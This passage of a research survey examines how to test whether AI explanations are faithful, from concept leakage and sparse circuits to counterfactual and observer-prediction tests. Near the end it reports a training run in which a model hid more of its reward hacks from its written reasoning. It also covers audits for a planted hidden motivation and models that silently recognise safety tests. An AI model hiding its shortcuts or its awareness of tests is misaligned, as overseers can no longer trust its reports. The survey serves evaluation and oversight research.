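Guide Labs tested its concept labels on people. Nine annotators first looked at lists of words that were typical of passages with a given concept, without seeing the label. In 55% of their responses they found a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found the words incoherent. Eight annotators then rated possible labels for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where each label came from:

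| Source of the label | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' concept list, written by a language model | 3.98 |
| Other annotators | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The labels therefore describe the passages at least as well as labels written by people. But the word lists came from labelled text, not from Steerling-8B, so the study doesn't show what the model's activations encode. The ratings also covered only about 0.1% of the concepts.

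A concept's activation can carry information that its label doesn't mention. This concept leakage is the counterpart of encoding the answer in a choice of features. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a concept labelled "sports" also carries information about gender.

Suppose the concept "sports" has an activation of 0.9 in passages about sportsmen and 0.7 in passages about sportswomen, and each unit of activation adds 5 to the logit for the word "captain". The concept then adds 4.5 to the logit in passages about men and 3.5 in passages about women. Switching it off lowers the logit by exactly those amounts, so the attribution passes every causal test. The user sees only "sports" and doesn't learn that gender changed the logit by 1.0.

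The four metrics could easily miss this too, because the model detects sports correctly in both kinds of passage, and the words the concept promotes most strongly may all be about sports.

Such leaks occur in practice. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) shows a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helped it recognise men. The paper notes that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly affect performance. Leakage can also occur when the concepts and the final prediction are trained separately. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found it in concepts trained before the final task was known, even when those concepts were irrelevant to the task.

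Information leaked in that study because the activations were continuous, so small differences carried extra information. Rounding each activation to 0 or 1 would remove the gender difference in the "sports" example. More flexible representations tend to make leakage worse, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Steerling-8B's activations are also continuous, between 0 and 1.

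*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage by comparing a model's version of a concept, Ĉ, with the true concept, C. If Y is the answer and I is mutual information, the concept leaks when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

One test for this, from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), checks whether a model is more accurate than the best possible predictor that uses only the true concepts. The paper exempts models with side channels, which can legitimately exceed that accuracy. Steerling-8B has two side channels, its unnamed concepts and its remainder, so this test wouldn't work for it.

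*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels between images. The shuffled labels no longer describe the images, so a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance, which is 10% on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage. LF-CBM, another design, leaked strongly because its final layer picked up class information from continuous activations.

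The same paper also replaces a model's own activations with the correct concept values. If accuracy drops, the model was relying on something other than the concepts. This test would take less compute to try on Steerling-8B because it needs no retraining. However, Guide Labs' labels show that a concept appears somewhere in a passage but not at which word, so accuracy would probably drop somewhat even without leakage.

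To limit leakage, Guide Labs always replaces the named concepts' activations with the correct labels early in training, which leaves no room for extra information. The replacement rate then falls to 50% in the main run and to zero by the end of the further training. The model has to learn to work without labels, but Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on its own activations allows leakage. The protection is therefore weakest in the final stages, when only the penalty for detecting the wrong concepts keeps the named concepts matched to their labels.

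### Comparing models with equal performance

OpenAI took a different approach, in which the same measurement applies to the specially trained model and the ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights are zero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* explains that each neuron in an ordinary network connects to every neuron in the next layer, while each neuron in these sparse models connects to only a few. After every training step, the method keeps the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

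The researchers trained the models on Python code, then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. An algorithm removed as many nodes (neurons and similar units) as possible while keeping the error on the task at a fixed level. Removing a node meant freezing it at its average activation.

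The comparison matched the two models on how well they predicted code in general and how well their circuits did on each task, and it used the same method to find both models' circuits. It measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, which are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. On average, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

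Counting edges favours sparse models, though. If a circuit in a dense model connects ten nodes to ten others, it has 100 edges, because all the weights are nonzero. The same 20 nodes would have about ten edges in a model where one weight in ten is nonzero. Part of the 16-fold difference could therefore come from the training constraint. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to read, but they don't show that the model needs fewer parts to do the task.

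The strongest evidence for the circuits comes from a prediction about the complete model. One circuit computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal. The complete model did make mistakes on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

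### Are the small circuits the ones the model uses?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison with small models trained on simple stories, and counted nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, the difference was smaller and appeared in only two of the three sparse models. The sparse models' advantage therefore doesn't come only from counting edges, although the replication didn't give the models the same number of nonzero weights.

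But the circuits often differed from what the model was doing. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. The nonsense circuit was larger, which is reassuring, but the method shouldn't have found a small circuit for a skill the model had no reason to learn.

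Another task used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. In those sentences, a circuit can choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The complete model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the required accuracy, but many of these found only the rule based on the second name.

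*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes between an explanation that gives the same outputs as a model and one that also matches its internal steps. The size comparison checks only the outputs. Both the sparse and the dense circuits could contain steps that their models don't use, and the sizes alone don't show which is affected more.

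Drori blames the search algorithm and doesn't conclude that sparse training has failed. The replication also set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but Drori now thinks that setting them to their average values, as OpenAI did, might have been more faithful. A reply to the post suggests a stricter test, in which a circuit would have to keep working no matter which of the discarded nodes an adversary switched off or left on.

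Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They set the weight to zero, see which predictions change, and have a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then restore the weight only where the rule applies. For the rule to count as good, this must recover at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else must recover no more than 25%. The rule must also apply to at most half of the text and work on text the language model hasn't seen.

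| Model | Weights with a rule that works on the original text | Weights with a rule that works reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest to compare because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model had 1.6 times as many explained weights as the other on the original text and more than six times as many on new text, so testing on new text strengthened the result.

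Even so, explaining a model one weight at a time suits sparse models but not dense ones. A dense model spreads its computation over many weights, so few of them have a large effect individually. Dense models might be easier to explain in terms of groups of weights, which this test doesn't consider. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it does, and 85% of the nonzero weights in the best sparse model had no reliable rule.

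The benefit may also depend on how a model becomes sparse. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from an already trained vision transformer. The circuits in the original network used 7.3% of its attention heads and neurons, and those in the pruned versions used 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points more. With 90% of the weights removed, the circuits were also slightly less faithful. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained language models at five levels of sparsity, including fully dense. These models had about 416 million parameters, making them much larger than Drori's. Conclusions about their circuits depended on the method used to extract and compare them.

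## How do these problems appear when the explanation is written text?

Steerling-8B's attributions are part of the arithmetic that produces its output. But when a language model explains its answer in writing, it generates the explanation like any other text, and nothing in the model's design makes the explanation match whatever produced the answer. A written explanation also doesn't rank the words of the question, so a tester can't delete them in order of importance. Researchers instead change the question and check whether the explanation accounts for what happens to the answer.

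### Passing a test by mentioning everything

Atanasova and colleagues introduced the counterfactual test in 2023. The tester inserts a word into a question and asks the model again. If the answer changes, the tester searches the new explanation for the inserted word.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's explanation mentions an added word that affected its answer. In two examples, the language model Qwen2.5-72B had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the first example, one sentence says that a teacher is telling students in a museum to be quiet, and the other says that the teacher wants the class to enjoy the trip. The model answered "neutral". Adding "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed the answer to "contradiction", and the explanation passed because it mentioned "exultantly". In the second example,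 changing "building" to "greyish building" raised the model's confidence that a man was outdoors from 0.2% to 93.8%. The explanation failed because it didn't mention the colour.

The counterfactual test scores a model by the share of answer-changing words that its explanations mention. Siegel and colleagues call a metric α-gameable if some model can score α on it even though the words its explanations mention are statistically independent of which words mattered. They prove that the counterfactual test is 1-gameable, so a model can get a perfect score with explanations that give no information about which words mattered.

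A model that repeats the whole question in every explanation is enough for the proof. Its explanations include every inserted word, so it scores 1 as long as at least one insertion changes an answer. Its mentions are still independent of influence, because it mentions each word whether or not that word influences the answer. More generally, a model that mentions each inserted word at random with probability p has an expected score of p.

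In an invented example, a tester inserts 100 words, of which 20 change the answer:

| Explanations | Influential words mentioned (of 20) | Other words mentioned (of 80) | Counterfactual test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole question | 20 | 80 | **1.00** | undefined |
| Short | 15 | 5 | 0.75 | **0.69** |
| Longer | 19 | 24 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

The counterfactual test ranks the repeated questions first, although they don't show a reader which words mattered. The short explanations are much more informative because they include 75% of the influential words and only about 6% of the others.

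### Correlation and the length of explanations

The same four researchers had proposed a remedy in 2024, the correlational counterfactual test. It measures the correlation between whether the explanation mentions a word and how far the word shifts the model's probabilities. Their 2025 paper adds a simpler version that records only whether the answer changed. Let h be the share of influential words that the explanations mention, m the share of other words that they mention, and k the number of influential words divided by the number of others. Then

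correlation = √k · (h − m) / √[(hk + m) · ((1 − h)k + 1 − m)].

If a model mentions words independently of their influence, h equals m and the correlation is zero. If it mentions everything, the formula divides zero by zero. A model's expected score is therefore positive only if its explanations contain some information about which words matter. In the experiments, the simpler version accounted for 92% of the variation in the 2024 version, while the original counterfactual test accounted for only 9%.

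However, correlation is sensitive to the length of the explanations. In the table, the longer explanations do better on the counterfactual test and worse on correlation. One model could produce both rows if given different instructions. Siegel and colleagues saw this effect with Qwen2.5-72B, which scored higher on both correlational tests when they asked it to be concise.

This happens because influential words are rare. On one common-sense task, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer. If 1.4% of the words in the invented example were influential, the short explanations would have a correlation of 0.31 instead of 0.69, even with h and m unchanged. The correlation would fall because the irrelevant words they mention would far outnumber the influential ones.

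This complicates comparisons between models, because inserted words change some models' answers more often than others'. If explainability training makes a model less sensitive to odd adjectives, its correlation can fall even though its explanations are as informative as before. A tester could choose insertions separately for each model so that the same share of them change its answers, but the models would then face different questions.

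Siegel and colleagues' alternative, F-AUROC, doesn't depend on how rare influential words are. They ask the model for explanations of several lengths, plot h against m for each, and measure the area under the outer edge of the points. A score of 0.5 means the mentions carry no information, and 1 is perfect. In the invented example, the short explanations alone would score 0.84 and the longer ones 0.83, so the large difference between them almost disappears. A model that could produce both would score 0.91. F-AUROC therefore rewards a model for following instructions about length, which a model trained to give one kind of explanation might not do.

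The study covered 75 language models, and larger models gave more faithful explanations than smaller ones in the same family. It also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The two versions often lay at different points on the same curve of h against m. In these cases, instruction tuning changed how much the explanations mentioned without clearly making them better at picking out the influential words. This change could easily have looked like a gain or loss in faithfulness if it had been measured with a single correlation.

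All of these scores look only for the inserted word, so they miss synonyms and count "the colour is irrelevant" as a mention of the colour. Siegel and colleagues insert only adjectives and adverbs, and warn that a model trained on such a score could learn to mention only those kinds of words. Cheah and colleagues also reported their gains in correlation on the kind of test they had trained for.

### Can an observer predict the model's answers?

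Another approach is to judge an explanation by its usefulness rather than its exact wording. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

They turned seven public datasets into yes/no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. A model answers a question and explains its answer. The observer, another language model, sees the question, the answer and a related question, and predicts how the first model will answer the related one. It makes one prediction without the explanation and another with it. Most of the related questions are real cases from the same dataset that differ in at most two features. The score, normalised simulatability gain, is

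gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the gain is 0.30.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They used 7,000 pairs of questions and averaged the results over five observers. Explanations from every model raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. The gain depended heavily on the subject, averaging 42.8% on diabetes but 6.0% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

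Explanations misled all five observers in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the leading ones. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Sex must have affected at least one of the answers, but the explanation didn't mention it. Such cases weren't typical. On the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did.

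The gain rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones. This only partly agrees with the trend Siegel and colleagues found, though the two studies use different tests and mostly different models.

The highest possible gain also differs between models. If a model gives different answers to the same question on different runs, even an observer who knows its usual answer will sometimes be wrong. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible gain at 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were almost equal, at 35.6% for Qwen and 34.9% for Gemma, but these are 46% and 38% of the highest possible gain for each model.

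### Explanations from another model

An explanation could help an observer without containing information that only the explained model has. For example, it might remind the observer that chest pain is a sign of heart disease. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Much like the crossed design, this swaps the explainer and keeps the explained model fixed.

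| Model family | Gain with own explanations | Gain with another family's explanations | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Every family's own explanations did better than borrowed ones, and none of the 95% confidence intervals for the differences included zero. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the borrowed explanations, written by a different model that knew only the question and the answer, still gave the observer 88% to 95% of the gain.

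Comparisons of two models on this test should also report the gain from borrowed explanations. Suppose training raises a model's gain from 30% to 36%, but the gain from borrowed explanations of that model also rises, from 28% to 34%. The model's answers have become easier for anyone to explain, but its advantage in explaining itself is still 2 percentage points.

The test covers only choices between two answers, and the observers weren't the strongest models available. Mayne and colleagues also warn that the gain is an average, so it may not give enough assurance where a single failure would be serious.

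### Consistency with behaviour or with the process behind it

Parcalabescu and Frank argued in 2024 that tests of this kind measure self-consistency, or whether a model's explanations agree with its answers, rather than whether the explanations describe its internal process. They thought tests based on the model's probabilities had an advantage over tests based on its text. Siegel and colleagues' version without probabilities gave nearly the same scores, which suggests that this advantage is small.

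A hypothetical pair of lending models shows why the objection matters. Both approve applicants in rich areas and explain each approval by the applicant's high income, but one model uses income and the other uses postcode. In the lender's records, an applicant's postcode always reveals their income bracket, so the two models give the same answer for every real applicant. An observer can therefore predict both models equally well from the explanation, even though it is true of only one.

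A tester could only tell the models apart by asking about an applicant with a low income and a rich postcode. The records contain no such applicant, and Mayne and colleagues avoid invented cases because these may be unrealistic or medically inconsistent. Realistic questions keep the test close to the model's normal behaviour, but they preserve the correlations that can hide its real reasons.

In *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue more broadly against testing language models by changing their inputs. A model can give different answers to the same question, and removing a comma can also change its answer. It may keep predicting a review's sentiment after every emotional word is removed, because it relies on what it learned in training. Asking for an explanation can itself affect the model's decision.

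Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of random answers by asking two of the models the same questions many times. The comma isn't a clear counterexample. If removing it changes the answer, it did influence the model, and an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete, even if mentioning it would be strange.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. The advantage of a model's own explanations is some evidence against this, but the advantage is small and, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues about a similar result, needn't involve introspection. Self-consistency may be enough for a user who only wants to know how a model will treat the next applicant, but it isn't enough for an auditor who needs to know whether the model uses postcodes.

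### Training models to explain themselves

Developers can train a language model on examples of correct explanations if they can determine which explanations are correct. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses established interpretability methods to determine this. It trains models to describe what their internal features represent, how their internal activations affect one another, and which words in the input influenced the output. With tens of thousands of examples, the models learned to answer new questions of these kinds to some extent. They generally explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other models were much more capable.

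The new questions do test generalisation, but their answers still come from the same interpretability methods. If a method systematically gives too much weight to certain words, a model can learn the same error and still score well on new questions. An independent check would use the explanations to predict the effect of an edit that the training methods never measured.

Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These oracles worked on tasks far from their training data. For example, researchers had trained a model to play Taboo, giving hints for a secret word without saying it. An oracle extracted the word from the model's activations. Because the researchers knew the word, they could check the answer without relying on another explainer. But an oracle that can identify what a model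 has stored may still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

Mayne and colleagues applied their observer test to Olmo 3, a language model with published checkpoints from several stages of training. The results suggest that explanations may become more faithful during the later stages. Nothing suggests that Olmo 3 was trained to improve this score, so the result is less likely to reflect adaptation to the test.

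They also suggest using the gain itself as a training goal. This could help, but a model could raise its score by changing its answers instead of its explanations. Suppose a model learns to diagnose every patient over 50 with heart disease and states this rule in its explanation. An observer reading this explanation will predict every answer correctly, so the gain will be perfect, but the diagnoses will be poor. The explanation would be faithful, but only because training had replaced the model's old reasoning with a rule that is easy to state. Developers who trained on this score would have to check that the model's answers hadn't become worse or cruder.

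### Private codes in written explanations

A natural-language autoencoder consists of two models. A verbaliser describes a hidden activation in words, and a reconstructor tries to recreate the activation from the description. If the recreated activation is close to the original, the description gets a high score. The method needs no human labels, which makes it attractive for checking large models.

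In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) shows that a description can score highly even if some of its statements are false. Suppose an activation comes from a report about a storm in Lisbon, but the description places it in Porto. If the reconstructor produces nearly the same activation for both cities, the error barely lowers the score.

Dingeto tested a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on web text and found a reconstruction score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of these changes clearly lowered the score. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because the test missed most cases of a topic that the activation was known to contain. But the score stayed high after paraphrasing and fell sharply when Dingeto hid the content words, so it seems to depend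 more on the general subject than on the details.

Dingeto found a written version of the codes that selectors and classifiers develop, in small models trained on artificial stories where every fact was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbaliser used false words that the reconstructor had learned to interpret. These words had meaning only for that pair of models. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbaliser's descriptions, the share of claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23% for the facts where codes had formed, while true claims still affected it.

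Dingeto also tried training the explained model so that its activations moved closer to their reconstructions. This removed facts that other methods had been able to read from the activations, though the model predicted text as well as before. The model matched its explanations better partly because it had lost information they left out. A tester who checked only the reconstruction score and text prediction would have missed this loss.

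### Training the model so that its explanations can be checked

Dingeto's solution, RECAP, trains the model to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. It adds simple linear predictors to a hidden layer and minimises

loss = language-modelling loss + w · error in predicting the chosen facts,

where w is a weight. The correct facts come from the text, so the model can't reduce the error by discarding them. After training, Dingeto ignores these predictors and fits new ones, called probes, because the originals might have adapted to the model.

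Most of the 512 chosen words are absent from any given passage, so one version of the training reached a low error by always predicting "absent". The new probes showed that the words had not become any easier to read. Giving more weight to the rare cases in which a word was present solved the problem.

In the artificial stories, new verbalisers described the chosen facts almost perfectly and the codes disappeared. The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text:

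| Pythia-160M | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Probes' ability to detect the chosen words | 0.77–0.80 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Share of the verbaliser's stated words that are true | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Share of the words present that the verbaliser states | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Probe's ability to tell true claims from false ones | 0.823 | 0.965 |
| The same, after an attacker edits the explanation | 0.508 | 0.952 |

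The first row and the last two use a scale on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The attacker replaced true words with false ones and chose the edits that kept the reconstruction score as high as possible. This removed about 87% of the penalty for lying, so the score was almost useless as a check. The probe still caught most of the lies in the model trained with RECAP, because the probe reads the activations, which the attacker couldn't edit.

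This is better evidence of a model effect than most studies of explainability training provide, because Dingeto trained new probes and verbalisers in the same way for both models. The improvement therefore can't come from an explainer that adapted to the RECAP model while that model was being trained. But more than half of the words in the written explanations were still false, so the main advantage is being able to check the text.

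The benefit is also limited to the chosen words, and on other words the probe did slightly worse with RECAP than without it (0.66 against 0.70). Fine-tuning without the extra predictors erased the improvement within a few hundred steps. The chosen facts were present in the activations, but the model hardly used them, and its behaviour barely changed when Dingeto replaced the activations. RECAP can therefore confirm that a model stores a fact, but not that the fact influenced its answer. The results come from small models and mostly from single runs.

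### Penalising what a model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this text to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. But if training penalises the model for what the text contains, the text may change while the behaviour continues.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's approach to safety for the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an analysis meant to estimate how training affects written reasoning. Google analysed an existing small run in which training had put direct pressure on that text. The run wasn't part of any production model.

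Over the run, the model used terms related to hacking 61% less often, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone who judged it by its written reasoning. But signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

By a rough calculation, which assumes that the signs of hacking are proportional to the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. The number of hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% fall in hacking terms therefore overstates the fall in mentioned hacks, which was about 10%. The model probably also used fewer of these terms when it did discuss a hack.

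In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden during training, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the text caused the change, but the runs were small and the evidence depends on how well Google could recognise a hack from the solution.

The share of hacks that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. This share is much like a score on the counterfactual test, with hacks in place of influential words. Google could calculate it only because it had identified the hacks from the solutions rather than from the model's reasoning. A count based on the reasoning would have missed any hacks the model didn't mention.

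Cheah and colleagues also train the text of explanations, but they reward a model for mentioning what affected its answer. In Google's run, pressure on the text instead seems to have led the model to mention its shortcuts less often. Training on written explanations can therefore make them more or less faithful, depending on what the training rewards. When two models have been trained differently, a tester can't compare them fairly by reading their explanations. The tester has to use some other method to measure what each model did, and then check how much of that appears in the explanations.

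## What must a comparison show to support a safety claim?

A developer who has trained a model to be explainable may argue that it is safer to use than an ordinary one. The usual evidence is a higher faithfulness score, but the argument combines three claims that each need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model's explanations are more faithful on average | scores on typical inputs that are comparable between the models |
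| The explanations would reveal a particular kind of bad reason | the detection rate when the tester knows the model used that reason, and the false-alarm rate when it didn't |
| The model is safer to deploy | how often each model acts on bad reasons, how much harm follows, and what people do after reading the explanations |

### A high average can hide every bad decision

Suppose a bank's model makes 1,000 lending decisions. In 20 of them, it rejects the applicant because of their postcode, which the bank forbids, but the explanation gives the applicant's income as the reason. The other 980 explanations are correct. If a correct explanation scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.98, but an auditor who read all 1,000 explanations would not detect any of the 20 forbidden rejections.

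Model A in the table is this model. Model B also uses postcodes in 20 decisions, but makes different mistakes in its explanations.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct explanations of ordinary decisions (of 980) | 980 | 912 |
| Correct explanations of postcode decisions (of 20) | 0 | 18 |
| Average faithfulness | **0.98** | 0.93 |
| Detection rate | 0% | **90%** |
| Ordinary decisions wrongly blamed on postcode | **0** | 49 |
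| False-alarm rate | **0%** | 5% |

Model A has the better average, but only Model B would help the auditor. Testing more decisions wouldn't change this, because Model A would still average 0.98. The rarer the forbidden reason, the less it affects the average. If postcodes decided only 2 cases in 1,000 and Model A's explanations revealed neither, it would score 0.998.

A comparison must also report the false-alarm rate alongside the detection rate. Explanations that attributed every decision to the postcode would catch all 20 cases but be useless. Model B's explanations attribute 67 decisions to the postcode, 18 of them correctly, so about one warning in four is correct. If postcodes decided only 2 cases in 1,000, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 50 false alarms for every 2 correct warnings.

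To measure either rate, the tester must find out, without relying on the explanations, which decisions depended on the postcode. One way is to plant the flaw during training, as in the tests with known answers. Another is to change only the postcode in an application and see whether the decision changes.

Averaging detection rates across different kinds of flaw can hide a kind that a model's explanations rarely reveal. If the explanations reveal 95% of decisions based on postcode and 5% of those based on surname, the average detection rate is 50%, which describes neither. Testers should report the rate for each kind separately and highlight the lowest.

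Small tests also can't rule out a substantial miss rate. If explanations reveal the bad reason in 20 out of 20 independent cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit with 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 cases without a miss, and the result would still apply only to cases like the ones in the test.

The hardest restriction to overcome is that testers can only measure detection of flaws they already know about. Explanations are most valuable for flaws that nobody has thought of. A bank that already suspects its model of using postcodes can change the postcodes and see whether the model's decisions change, without needing an explanation. The best available substitute for testing on unknown flaws is to plant a flaw and not tell the investigators what it is.

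### Looking for a hidden motivation

Anthropic ran a test of this kind on its natural-language autoencoders, which pair a verbaliser with a reconstructor like those Dingeto studied. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motivation, which produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor had to work out the single motivation behind them.

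In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested whether auditors could find a motivation that training data had planted in a model. Without access to that data, auditors with the autoencoders succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors with other interpretability tools but no autoencoder succeeded in less than 3%. The explained model stayed frozen while the autoencoders trained, so this is evidence about a post-hoc explainer, not about explainability training. It is still a good example of how to test for detection, because success depended on finding the flaw and not on the explanation's average score. Such a test is more important here because the autoencoders' training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, as the paper points out.

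A detection rate of 15% is useful to someone looking for problems, provided they can confirm what they find. But an audit that finds nothing is very weak evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motivation, and auditors never accuse an innocent model. After one unsuccessful audit with a 15% detection rate, the chance is

0.10 × 0.85 / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) = 8.6%.

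With a detection rate of 95%, it would have fallen to about 0.6%. More audits would help if their chances of success were independent, but a flaw that one audit misses may also be hard for the others to detect.

Anthropic also used the autoencoders to look for signs that a model had recognised a safety test without mentioning it. The explanations contained such signs in 16% of runs in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, and on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark. On real conversations, from users who had allowed Anthropic to use their data for training, the figure was below 1%. The last figure is a check on false alarms, because real conversations aren't tests, but it doesn't show how often a model recognised a test and the explanations missed it.

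### When would the model be safer to deploy?

Even a good detection rate doesn't establish that a model is safer. Let N be the number of decisions, p the share that rest on a forbidden reason, d the detection rate, and r the chance that a reviewer corrects a decision after a true warning. The number of forbidden decisions that take effect is then

N · p · (1 − d · r).

All 20 of Model A's forbidden decisions take effect. If reviewers correct half of the decisions that Model B rightly flags, 20 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 11 of its forbidden decisions take effect. Suppose a third model, C, uses postcodes in only 2 decisions and reveals neither. Only those 2 forbidden decisions take effect, so the bank may prefer Model C even though its explanations don't help reviewers catch them.

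A comparison must also count any mistakes the training adds. Model B's explanations prevent 9 forbidden decisions, but if the training that produced them lowered accuracy by one percentage point, it would add 10 other mistakes per 1,000 decisions. The bank would then need to compare the harm from the two kinds of mistake. It would also need to measure r, because reviewers who see 49 false alarms may start to ignore the true ones.

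### Do better scores mean more useful explanations?

People can misread a faithful explanation or fail to act on it, so a safety claim that depends on reviewers needs evidence about how they use explanations. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) found that heat maps let users spot biases in simple settings but did little to help them understand models in complex ones. Deletion, insertion and a related metric were poor predictors of an explanation's usefulness. This work compared ways of explaining vision models, so it doesn't settle the matter for written explanations, but it suggests that a good score on these metrics can't simply be assumed to mean an explanation is useful.

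Fel considered two possible causes. Vision models may reason too differently from people, or heat maps may leave out too much because they show where a model looks but not what it recognises there. To test the first, Fel trained models to imitate human explanations. The models' strategies became more like people's, and their accuracy rose. This training could make a model easier for people to follow, but a closer match with human explanations is evidence only that the model's explanations are plausible.

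Asking users whether an explanation helped isn't a reliable alternative. Schuff and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people rated one of two decision aids as more helpful and trustworthy but performed significantly better with the other. In Schuff and colleagues' earlier work, irrelevant features such as word length distorted what people understood from heat maps over text, so an explanation can mislead a reader even when its numbers are correct.

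In two 2026 studies cited by Herrewijnen et al. (Palta et al.; Fan et al.), people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even when its answer was wrong. Such explanations may make users worse at noticing errors. Ajwani et al. (2025) call the problem "adversarial helpfulness". These findings concern persuasion and don't show whether explanations with higher faithfulness scores lead to better decisions.

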